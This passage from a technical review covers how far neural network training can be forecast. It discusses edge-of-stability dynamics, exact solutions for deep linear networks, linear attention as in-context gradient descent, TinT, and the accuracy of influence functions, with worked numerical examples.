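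They also tested whether forecasts recover after the catapult. They trained a network with one hidden layer for ten steps, took its first-order approximation at that point, and continued training both. The approximation matched the network's accuracy for learning rates up to about $4/\lambda_0$. An approximation made before the first step could not do this above the threshold. A forecaster could therefore do well for most of a run but badly for a short period near the start, so experimenters should score each stage of training separately.

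### The edge of stability

The catapult comes from starting with a learning rate $\eta$ too large for the initial curvature. A network can also start below the threshold and reach it through training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on the full dataset at every step and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The sharpness tended to rise to $2/\eta$ and then hover at or just above it, a condition they call the edge of stability.

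One run used a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the sharpness threshold at 200. When the sharpness crossed it, the weights began swinging back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time. The loss kept falling smoothly for about 215 more steps, until the swings were large enough to make it spike. It then rose and fell from one step to the next but kept decreasing over longer periods.

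Smaller steps would avoid the problem, but training would need many more of them. For VGG, a standard image-recognition network, the researchers followed the path that training would take with infinitely small steps and found that the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, whereas the network finished training in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16.

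Cohen and colleagues describe this behaviour as "inherently non-quadratic". Even a forecast that adds the curvature at the current weights to a first-order estimate wrongly predicts that training will diverge. But the learning rate alone is enough to predict roughly where the sharpness will settle. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold.

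These regularities are weaker in ordinary training, which uses small random batches. The sharpness then doesn't settle at a value predictable from the learning rate, though larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower. The sharpness also rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. A tiny network on a simple task may therefore never reach the edge of stability unless the experimenter picks a large learning rate.

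Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function that behaves in the same way and proved that, for a large region of starting points, training ends with the sharpness just below $2/\eta$. They note that two-layer networks can also converge when the sharpness starts above this threshold, but that it often ends up further below, so the two-weight network probably doesn't reproduce this effect accurately.

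More recent work treats large-step training as a dynamical system. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies bifurcation theory, which studies how a system's behaviour changes qualitatively when a setting passes a critical value. It cites a 2025 paper on chaos in gradient descent with large steps. Chaos makes forecasting harder because small errors in what the forecaster knows grow quickly.

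Even the two-weight network can become chaotic. Suppose its weights start equal, the training input and the correct answer are both 1, and the learning rate is 2. Each step then replaces the weight $a$ with $3a - 2a^3$. Writing $a$ as $\sqrt{2}\cos\varphi$ turns the step into

$$\sqrt{2}\cos\varphi \;\to\; -\sqrt{2}\cos 3\varphi$$

so any error in the angle $\varphi$ triples at every step. If the weights start at 0.5, the output after six steps is about 0.39. If they start at 0.501, it is about 0.02. A forecaster that knew the weights to within 0.2% could still predict the next step well, but its forecast for the sixth would be useless. In this situation, failure on a long-range forecast says little about whether a network has knowledge of its own weights.

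### Many steps in a deep linear network

With small steps, the whole training run of some multilayer networks can be forecast exactly, even though their kernel changes. These deep linear networks have several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, and the two-weight network is the simplest example. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that such networks can represent only linear functions of their input, but that adding a hidden layer dramatically changes the course of learning.

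Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the problem for learning rates small enough to treat training as a continuous process. For the two-weight network with a training input of 1, a correct answer of $s$ and equal starting weights, the output after $t$ steps is

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2 s \eta t}}{e^{2 s \eta t} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting output. This is an S-shaped curve. Suppose both weights start at 0.1, the correct answer is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The output starts at 0.01 and reaches only 0.07 after 100 steps, but it is at 0.36 after 200, 0.80 after 300 and 0.97 after 400.

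Learning starts slowly because the kernel is only 0.02 at first. The kernel grows with the weights, and learning speeds up. A forecaster who assumed that the kernel would stay at 0.02 would predict the first step almost exactly, but would predict an output of 0.09 after 400 steps. A one-step forecast also failed over the whole run in the two-example linear batch, but here it fails because the way the network responds to the same example changes.

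Saxe and colleagues also found that the difference $a^2 - w^2$ stays constant during training with small steps. This greatly reduces what a forecaster has to know. The kernel on the training example is $a^2 + w^2$, and

$$(a^2 + w^2)^2 = (a^2 - w^2)^2 + 4\,(a w)^2$$

so the output and the constant difference together fix the kernel at every later moment. A self-forecaster needs its current output and one number about its inner weights, and it can then predict the entire run. The number makes a large difference. Starting weights of 1 and 0.01 give the same initial output as two weights of 0.1 but a kernel fifty times as large, so the plateau disappears.

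For larger deep linear networks, the solution also requires the inputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. The relation between inputs and correct answers then splits into independent patterns, each with its own strength $s$. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, each pattern develops like a separate two-weight network, and the time it takes to learn is roughly proportional to $1/s$. The network learns the strongest patterns first, often in sudden jumps separated by long plateaus. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives further exact solutions between the fixed-kernel (lazy) and feature-learning (rich) regimes.

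Saxe and colleagues compared their curves with simulations that broke some of the assumptions. The curves were reasonable approximations for linear networks that started from small random weights and for networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. They warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depended on the task, which used 32 artificial input patterns.

The small-step assumption can fail even in linear networks. Cohen and colleagues tested whether ordinary gradient descent follows the small-step path until it reaches the edge of stability. It did for many of their networks, but not for a deep linear network or a transformer.

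## Tiny transformers, and gradient descent inside a forward pass

Language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers. Their distinctive part is attention, which lets each token collect information from the others. An attention layer uses learned weights to compute a query, a key and a value from every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns each query's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The token with that query then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share.

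Full transformers stack many of these layers with ordinary multilayer networks in between, and no short formula describes how a gradient step changes them. Such a formula does exist for a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax.

### A transformer with two weights

Suppose the prompt contains two example pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a query input of 1 with its answer left blank. Within a prompt, every answer is the same multiple of its input, but the multiple varies between prompts, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Each pair is one token.

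The layer scores each example by multiplying its input $x_i$ by the query input $x_q$ and by a weight $k$. (A single weight is enough here because the key weight and the query weight would only ever appear multiplied together.) The value is the example's answer $y_i$ times a weight $v$. Averaging score times value over the $n$ examples gives the output:

$$f = v\,k\,s \qquad s = x_q \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\,y_i$$

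This is the two-weight network with $s$ in place of the input, so a gradient step has the same form. In the example, the products $x_i y_i$ are 2 and 8, their mean is 5, and $s$ is 5. With $v = 0.5$ and $k = 0.2$, the layer outputs 0.5. The correct answer is 2, so the residual is −1.5. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves $v$ to 0.515 and $k$ to 0.2375, which raises the output to 0.6116. The tangent kernel is $(v^2 + k^2)\,s\,s'$, which gives a first-order forecast of 0.6088 for the new output.

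The step also changes the output on other prompts. If the examples are (1, −1) and (2, −2) and the query input is 1, then $s$ is −2.5 and the correct answer is −1. The step moves the output from −0.25 to −0.306, closer to the correct answer, even though the two prompts follow different rules. This happens because the output is correct on both prompts when the product $vk$ is 0.4, and the step raised $vk$ from 0.1 to 0.122.

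Here a forecaster can work out the missing label, which it usually can't do with a single labelled example. Both examples have answers twice their inputs, so the blank must be 2, and the residual can be computed from that label and the current output. The layer outputs 0.5 because it can only multiply $s$ by a fixed number. A forecast head with more computation available could therefore predict the direction of the update correctly while the model was still getting the answer wrong.

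### Separate weights, softmax and more layers

Real transformers train the key and query weights separately. In one dimension this makes the output $v\,k\,q\,s$, a product of three weights, and the formula for a step gains terms in the square and cube of the learning rate. The forecaster also needs to know how the old $k$ is split between the key and query weights. If we split the old $k$ of 0.2 into a key weight of 0.2 and a query weight of 1, the same step raises the output from 0.5 to 0.616. If we split it into two equal weights of about 0.447, the output rises to only 0.554, even though the two models give the same output for every prompt before the step.

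The difference builds up over a training run. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues that found markedly different learning trajectories for merged and separate weights in linear attention.

With the same prompt and the same two weights, a softmax layer outputs 1.55 instead of 0.5. Most of that output doesn't depend on how well the inputs match. When all the scores are close to zero, the shares are nearly equal, so the layer outputs roughly $v$ times the average answer, which is 1.5. A second attention head (a parallel set of attention weights in the same layer) can cancel this offset by subtracting a similar average. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) found that trained softmax models with at least two heads did better on regression prompts than models with one.

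*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that, for regression prompts and small enough starting weights, the training of a softmax layer approaches that of a linear layer as the prompts get longer. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues more broadly that linear attention can stand in for full transformers, citing findings that the two have similar training problems, such as steep and shallow directions in the loss and training better with Adam than with plain gradient steps. These similarities are a reasonable argument for studying linear attention, but they don't mean that a forecast formula derived for it will work for full transformers.

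Adding layers complicates the formula further, because each layer works on tokens that the previous one has already changed. The weights of different layers then multiply each other, and with the softmax in place they do so inside exponentials. At roughly this point, the formula becomes too complicated to be worth writing out.

The experimenter can still measure the true effect by taking the step and running the model again. Numerical differentiation, which means taking a much smaller step and scaling up the resulting change in output, gives the first-order forecast. In the two-weight layer, a learning rate of 0.0001 raises the output by 0.0010878. Multiplying by 100 gives 0.10878, very close to the exact first-order change of 0.10875. The trial step has to be small enough for curvature not to matter but large enough for the change to stand out from rounding error. Without a formula, though,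 the experimenter can't read off which facts about the model a forecaster needs.

### Forecasting whole training runs

Several recent papers solve the training of linear attention exactly, usually by restricting which weights can change. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, merge the key and query weights and fix the value weights. In the one-dimensional layer, this would leave only $k$ to train, and the output $v\,k\,s$ is linear in $k$. Their larger version is also linear in its trainable weights, because its prediction is the dot product of those weights with numbers computed from the prompt. The model is therefore a linear regression on those numbers, and the small-step form of the formula for a linear model's whole training run applies.

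Their solution closely matched simulated training for a model with inputs of 10 numbers, 110 trainable weights and 100 examples per prompt. When they trained it on 10 prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero but the loss on new prompts rose. With 100 prompts, the loss on new prompts fell throughout training. A forecaster with the formula and the data could have predicted both outcomes before the first training step.

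But fixing the value weights makes the model less useful for testing self-knowledge, because an outside predictor can then forecast its updates as easily as those of any other linear model.

Exact results also exist for more flexible models, under special starting conditions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps the key and query weights separate but starts them in a form where they can only stretch or shrink along fixed directions. It derives a conserved quantity, much like the constant difference between squared weights in a deep linear network. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) trains the key, query, value and input weights separately. If two other sets of weights are held at a fixed size, training reduces to one equation for a single number, whose fifth power plays the role of $vk$.

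*Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning* (2024) drops the special starting conditions and writes the equations in full generality, but analyses their behaviour in only two cases. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) approximates training in stages. From small starting weights, the model spends long periods near points where the loss is almost flat, and a linear approximation describes its path near each of them. In that model's first stage, the key and query weights barely move while other weights grow. A forecaster that extrapolated from this stage would wrongly predict that attention would not change.

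All these solutions assume very small steps and depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses linear attention under an idealised version of Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the size of an update across directions. It finds that all the attention heads learn at the same time.

### A gradient step on the model in the prompt

The two-weight layer can also be interpreted as taking one step of gradient descent on the linear model $y = w x$, starting from $w = 0$. At that point, the slope of the average loss over the example pairs is minus the mean of $x_i y_i$, or −5 for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves $w$ to 0.5, so the model predicts 0.5 for a query input of 1. The attention layer outputs the same number because its formula is the same calculation, with $vk$ as the learning rate.

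*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that this works in any number of dimensions by constructing the weights of a linear attention layer. The key and query weights copy the inputs, so each score is the dot product of an example's input with the query's. The value weights compute the fitted model's error on each example. The layer multiplies each error by its score, adds up the products and scales the sum by the learning rate, which gives exactly the change one gradient step would make to the fitted model's prediction.

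The layer applies the same operation to the examples, which lets several layers carry out several steps. After the first step, the fitted model accounts for 0.5 of the answer 2 and 1 of the answer 4. The layer subtracts these amounts, so the pairs become (1, 1.5) and (2, 3). A second layer with the same weights fits what is left and adds 0.375 to the prediction, for a total of 0.875, the same as a second gradient step would give. The network never represents $w$ as a separate number, only through its effects on the tokens.

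There are two kinds of gradient descent here, inner and outer. The inner one changes $w$, which belongs to the model fitted to the prompt and lasts only as long as the prompt. The outer one is ordinary training, which changes $v$ and $k$. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes the same distinction, describing learning from a prompt as happening without any change to the transformer's parameters. In the example, the outer step changed the learning rate of the inner gradient descent by raising $vk$ from 0.1 to 0.122.

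A layer that performs the inner step is therefore not forecasting its own update. The inner gradient of −5 depends only on the examples in the prompt. The outer gradient, −1.5 for $v$ and −3.75 for $k$, depends on the answer to the query and on the values of $v$ and $k$, and the layer does not compute it. The result does show that a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) can include a gradient calculation, and that a very simple network can do this when the model being updated is linear.

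### What trained models do

Suitable weights might exist without training ever finding them. To test whether training does find them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with 10 examples and 10-dimensional inputs. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step on a linear model, using the learning rate that worked best on average.

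The trained model and the one the researchers wrote by hand had the same loss and made almost the same predictions on 10,000 new problems. They also responded in nearly the same way to changes in the query, which is a stricter comparison. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights visibly matched the handwritten ones, and a model with weights halfway between the two sets did equally well. When the researchers made the inputs larger than any seen in training, both models got worse together.

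Models with two and five layers matched plain gradient descent less closely, outperforming the same number of gradient steps. Their behaviour fitted GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for curvature, though the researchers had to tune two settings per layer to get this match for the five-layer model. A single softmax layer performed worse than gradient descent, which the researchers attribute to the offset described earlier.

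Other researchers dispute that gradient descent is the right description of deeper models. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers implement a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the two descriptions may be closer than they seem. The difference still matters to a forecaster, because a second-order method needs fewer layers to reach the same accuracy.

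### The objection about real language models

Researchers found these results exciting partly because of mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a model that itself runs an optimisation process. If language models learned from their prompts by gradient descent, they would be clear examples. The blog post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* argues that the evidence doesn't show that they do.

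Its main objection is that the regression problems are unlike the prompts people give to language models. A model that sees several countries paired with their capitals and then answers "Berlin" for Germany had learned that answer before the prompt, and used the examples only to identify the kind of question. The regression models had to learn the rule from the prompt, and the researchers trained them specifically to do that, whereas nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from examples.

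The post's author is also skeptical of the reliance on linearity. One gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation on the query, so the author thinks it is almost a given that a linear layer can represent it. That seems a little too dismissive, because the layer's output is linear in the query but not in the prompt as a whole, and training could have found other weights. The author credits von Oswald and colleagues for checking what training finds. The complaint is stronger for the deeper and nonlinear models, where the match with plain gradient descent was imperfect and GD++ had free settings that could be adjusted until it fitted.

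The post is harsher about a second paper, by Dai and colleagues (2022), which tested GPT models directly and claimed that they secretly perform gradient descent. Dai and colleagues rewrote attention to look like a gradient update, but according to the post they never identified the loss behind that gradient. They also found that learning from a prompt changed the model in ways that resembled fine-tuning more than random noise did. The post argues that any two changes that improve performance will probably resemble each other more than they resemble noise.

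In partial defence, one commenter pointed out that GD++ is almost identical to the ordinary dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression, so it may be less ad hoc than it looks. Another cited evidence that a rough prediction of the next word can be read from a language model's middle layers and improves from layer to layer, as it would if the model were refining a guess. The post's author answered that predictions would improve with depth in any layered network. Stronger evidence would be a single method of reading the prediction that worked equally well at every layer, and the available measurements showed small but real losses when a method was moved from one layer to another.

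Von Oswald and colleagues had written that they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Based on the evidence in the two papers, the objection seems right about language models but does not undermine the small-model result.

### Simulating one transformer's training inside another

To compute its own update exactly, a transformer would have to do for itself what the linear layer does for a one-weight model. In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023) designed a transformer for a related task. Their model, TinT, runs a smaller language model, calculates an approximate gradient for it, updates it and then runs the updated version, all in one forward pass.

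TinT can't store the smaller model's weights among its own, because it has to update them during a forward pass, when its own weights can't change. So the researchers supply the smaller model's weights as extra tokens at the start of the input, where attention can read and modify them. The training examples come after these tokens.

Even with many shortcuts, TinT has to be about eight to ten times the size of the model it trains. These are the sizes for four models from the OPT family of language models:

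| Simulated model (parameters) | TinT (parameters) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.2 billion | 9.6 |
| 350 million | 3.4 billion | 9.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.8 billion | 8.3 |
| 2.7 billion | 21.8 billion | 8.1 |

Running a copy of the smallest model takes about 0.4 billion parameters, roughly three times the size of the original. Computing the gradient and applying the update each take about the same number.

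TinT takes considerable shortcuts. It updates only the value weights in the attention layers, ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention scores, and uses a first-order approximation elsewhere. Panigrahi and colleagues say an exact version would be orders of magnitude larger. Each additional training step also adds depth, so they stopped at three steps.

If a network needs to be eight times as large as whatever it simulates, it can't simulate itself. Enlarging it doesn't help, because the thing to be simulated grows too. This is a strong reason to doubt that an ordinary transformer could run its own training in full inside a forward pass, but it isn't a proof. The ratio describes one design, and nobody has shown that it's the smallest possible. A network that uses the same weights in many layers, or that writes out intermediate results and reads them back, can also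 do much more computation than its number of weights suggests. To simulate its own training, it would still need access to its own weights as data, which ordinary transformers don't have.

A self-forecast also requires much less than a simulation does. In the two-weight layer, a forecaster can get the first-order change in an output from the tangent kernel without building an updated copy of the layer.

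TinT's results give some reason to think that rough calculations can provide much of the benefit of fine-tuning in larger models too. Panigrahi and colleagues tested the 125-million-parameter model on seven text-classification tasks with 32 examples each. Its average accuracy was 50.5% when it only read the examples in its prompt, 74.6% after real fine-tuning and 76.4% with TinT's approximate updates. The two kinds of update could still have changed individual answers differently, and a model forecasting its own updates would have to get those changes right. The researchers also built TinT by hand, so it provides little evidence about whether training would produce anything like it.

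## Influence functions and the effect of an example on finished training

A forecast for one gradient step predicts how a model would change if it trained on an example once more. But someone trying to explain a finished model usually wants to know how it would have turned out if the example had never been in the training data. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by training again without the example and comparing the two models.

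An example's effect on the next update can differ greatly from its effect on the finished model, because the other examples limit how much the finished model changes when that example is removed. Suppose a linear model has two weights and 104 training examples. A hundred of them have the input (1, 0) and determine the first weight, and the other four have the input (0, 1) and determine the second. After training, the model's output is too high by 1 on one of the hundred and by 0.5 on one of the four. With a learning rate of 0.1, another gradient step on the first of these examples lowers the output at (1, 1) by 0.1, and a step on the second lowers it by 0.05. Leave-one-out retraining reverses the order. Removing the first example raises the output at (1, 1) by only 0.01, while removing the second raises it by 0.167, because 99 examples remain to determine the first weight and only three remain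 for the second.

Leave-one-out retraining takes one training run per example, which is a lot of computation for a large dataset. The influence function is a formula that estimates the result without retraining. Frank Hampel introduced it in statistics in 1974.

### Deriving the influence function

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise it. Pick one example, with loss $L(\theta)$, and reduce its share of the average by a small amount $\epsilon$. Training now minimises

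$$J(\theta) - \epsilon\, L(\theta)$$

With $\epsilon = 1/n$ the example drops out entirely. The slope of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so the new weights have to satisfy

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \epsilon\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

When $\epsilon$ is zero, the solution is $\theta^*$. When $\epsilon$ is slightly above zero, the weights move by some small amount $\Delta$. If $H$ is the curvature of $J$, the left side goes from zero to about $H\Delta$. The right side is about $\epsilon g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the example's loss at $\theta^*$. Setting the two equal gives $\Delta = \epsilon H^{-1} g$, and leaving the example out completely gives

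$$\text{change in weights} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1} g$$

With a single weight, multiplying by $H^{-1}$ means dividing the gradient by the curvature. With several weights, it divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of $H$ by the curvature in that direction. If changing a weight would sharply raise the loss on many other examples, its curvature is high and it moves little.

For squared error, the change in output at another input $x'$ is then

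$$\text{change in output at } x' \approx \frac{r}{n}\, \nabla f(x')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f(x)$$

where $r$ is the residual on the removed example $x$, and $\nabla f$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. Without the $H^{-1}$, the product of the two lists would be the tangent kernel, and the formula would be a first-order forecast for one step with the sign reversed. The inverse curvature accounts for the response of all the other examples. It is also additional information that a forecaster needs, since $H$ depends on the whole training set.

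The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that $1/n$ is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Logistic regression with weight decay has a single minimum and is easy to train until it reaches it. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions.

### A test with three data points

The third assumption can fail badly even when the first two hold. For example, the one-weight model can be fit to three points with inputs 1, 1 and 2 and correct answers 1, 2 and 5. The best slope is the sum of input times answer divided by the sum of squared inputs, or $13/6 \approx 2.167$. Without the third point it is $3/2 = 1.5$, so leaving that point out changes the slope by −0.667.

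The influence function gives a change of −0.222, a third of the true change. The fitted model outputs 4.333 at the third point, so the residual is −0.667 and the gradient is −1.333. The curvature is the average squared input, which is 2. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and then by $n = 3$ gives the estimate.

The estimate is too small because it uses the wrong curvature. The third point supplies 4 of the 6 units in the sum of squared inputs, so removing it leaves the other points much less able to resist a change in the slope. The influence function divides by the full 6 when it should divide by the remaining 2. The fraction that the point supplies, $4/6$, is its leverage, the share of the fitted value at a point that is determined by that point's own label. If the third label rose by 1, the fitted value there would rise by 2/3. Dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage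 gives the exact answer, for this point and for the other two:

| Point left out | True change in slope | Influence estimate | Leverage | Estimate divided by (1 − leverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.233 | +0.194 | 1/6 | +0.233 |
| (1, 2) | +0.033 | +0.028 | 1/6 | +0.033 |
| (2, 5) | −0.667 | −0.222 | 2/3 | −0.667 |

The influence function puts the three points in the right order of importance, but only narrowly. If the third label is 4 instead of 5, the estimates become +0.139 for the first point and −0.111 for the third, while the true changes are +0.167 and −0.333. The first point then appears more important than the third, although the third matters twice as much.

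### Leverage when there are many weights

The three leverages in the table add up to 1, the number of weights in the model. Leverages add up to the number of weights in ordinary linear regression in general, so the average leverage is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With 10 weights and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.001 and the correction is negligible. With half as many weights as examples, the average is 0.5 and the standard estimate typically gives only about half of the true change.

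*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes making this correction routinely. The correction is no longer exact in logistic regression, because an example's leverage includes the changing factor $p(1-p)$, but it takes very little computation.

The researchers tested the rescaled influence function on five classification tasks, using logistic regression on features that an existing method had extracted from images, emails or sound recordings. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the true effects with the estimates from the standard and rescaled influence functions. The standard function typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled one was close to the truth in nearly every case. The two estimates converged when examples greatly outnumbered features or when the researchers added strong weight decay, which provides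 curvature that remains after examples are removed.

People often use influence functions to rank examples, and researchers had noticed that the rankings tended to be good even when the estimated sizes of the effects were wrong. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, this happens because the standard estimate is too small by about the same factor for every example when all the examples have similar leverage, which leaves the order intact. If leverage varies, the order can change, as it did with the altered label above. In their task of telling cats from dogs, with 2,048 features and 9,600 images, groups of images they had selected in different ways needed different corrections, and the standard estimate put the groups in the wrong order.

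Rescaling is less reliable for groups of examples because it adds up their individual effects. In the three-point example, removing both points with input 1 raises the slope by 0.333. The rescaled estimates add up to 0.267 and the standard ones to 0.222. Removing either point increases the other's leverage, and neither sum includes this increase.

*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) studies the true leave-one-out effects instead of the estimates. If the number of weights is fixed and the number of examples grows, the effect of an example comes to depend on that example alone. When the two numbers are comparable, it also depends on all the other training examples. Cui gives a formula that still predicts the overall distribution of effects for models trained with a convex loss on normally distributed inputs. In a simulation with 4,000 weights and 8,000 examples,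 most examples moved the weights by a small or moderate amount and a few moved them much further, as the formula predicted.

Cui's analysis also suggests that influential examples tend to lie near the decision boundary, where the model is least confident in the label. A model using only its own confidence could therefore estimate which examples have more influence on average, but it would need information about the rest of the training set to predict the influence of an individual example.

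### The dispute over neural networks

Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions into modern machine learning. They checked the estimates by removing one example at a time, continuing training from the finished weights, and measuring the change in loss on a test example. For a convolutional network with about 2,600 weights, the estimates agreed well with retraining. They also got good estimates when the curvature was negative in some directions, although the derivation assumes it is positive in all of them. The usual remedy for negative curvature is damping, which adds a small positive number to the curvature in every direction.

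Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extended by comparing the estimated and true effects of training examples. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Their smallest networks, for which they could compute the exact curvature, learned to classify iris flowers from four measurements. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

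On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), they used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. When the networks were trained with weight decay, the correlation was 0.87 for the small convolutional network from Koh and Liang's check, 0.51 for LeNet, which has 44,000 weights, and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. They concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in very deep and wide ones.

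Other results in the same paper are less consistent with that conclusion. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), VGG13, a fairly deep network, had a correlation of 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it. The correlation also depended heavily on the test image, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small convolutional network.

The true effects were uncertain in the largest experiment, which used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. The correlations between estimated effects and those measured by retraining were below 0.15. But training the same model for two more passes through all the data lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679. Extra training could easily hide the effect of leaving out one photograph, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates.

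Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times from different random starting weights and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They also found that the test loss of a small network trained on MNIST jumped sharply during retraining, a sign that the network had left the minimum where it started. Influence functions describe only small movements around that minimum.

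The paper also criticizes Spearman correlation because it compares only the rankings of the estimated and true changes. The correlation was 0.85 both for an iris network whose estimates matched the true changes and for an MNIST network whose estimates were far from them.

The iris result is a weaker rebuttal than it looks, because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its weights. That problem is close to logistic regression, where influence functions should work however deep the network is. Their larger experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, also agree with Basu and colleagues that the correlation falls sharply as networks grow. But the criticism of single training runs seems right, and it applies to any test of forecasts about training.

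### The proximal Bregman response function

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement into five parts to look for its source.

An influence function's estimate can differ from the result of retraining for five reasons. First, a network can have many minima, and retraining from random weights may lead to a different one, whereas an influence function describes movement around the current one. Second, damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current weights. Third, if training stopped before reaching a minimum, retraining also includes the training that was left to do. The last two reasons are ordinary errors, one from the straight-line approximation and the other from shortcuts in computing the inverse curvature.

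For most of the neural networks they tried, the two ordinary errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people had been using to check them. They call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If $\theta_s$ are the current weights, finished or not, it is the set of weights $\theta$ that minimises

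$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\, L(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training examples. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one. For squared error, it is half the squared difference. The second term rewards a higher loss on the example being removed. The third keeps the weights close to their old values, and $\lambda$ is the amount of damping. The PBRF is the model that results from undoing the fit to one example while changing the other predictions and the weights as little as possible.

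In the three-point regression, with training finished and no damping, the PBRF gives a slope of 1.5, the same as leave-one-out retraining. The two differ if training stopped early. If it stopped at a slope of 1, retraining from there without the third point raises the slope to 1.5. The slope rises because the model hadn't finished learning from the other two points, not because the third had been holding it down. The PBRF leaves out the unfinished training and gives a fall of 3, and the influence function gives a fall of 1. Both have the right direction, but they overstate the fall of 0.667 that removing the point causes in a finished model, because the residual was still large when training stopped.

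Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with all three candidates for the truth, using networks trained on MNIST and randomly chosen examples to remove. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
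| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the columns is too consistent to be an accident. Their LeNet figure for retraining from the current weights is half that of Basu and colleagues, probably in part because Basu and colleagues tested only the examples with the largest estimated influence for LeNet. When Basu and colleagues tested examples with low estimated influence on their small convolutional network, its correlations also fell considerably.

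Influence functions and the PBRF agree partly because the PBRF was built to match what influence functions compute. But the PBRF allows the network to respond nonlinearly, so the two could still have differed, and they mostly didn't. The error from the linear approximation also shrank as networks got wider, as the theory of very wide networks would suggest.

In a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text, unfinished training was the largest source of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. Language model training generally stops before reaching a minimum, so other small transformers should show the same result.

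### Which question a forecast should answer

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, that any claim about an example's influence depends on three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to the example (such as removing it or giving it more weight), and the training process that turns that change into a new model. Two methods that make different choices can rank examples differently even if both are computed perfectly.

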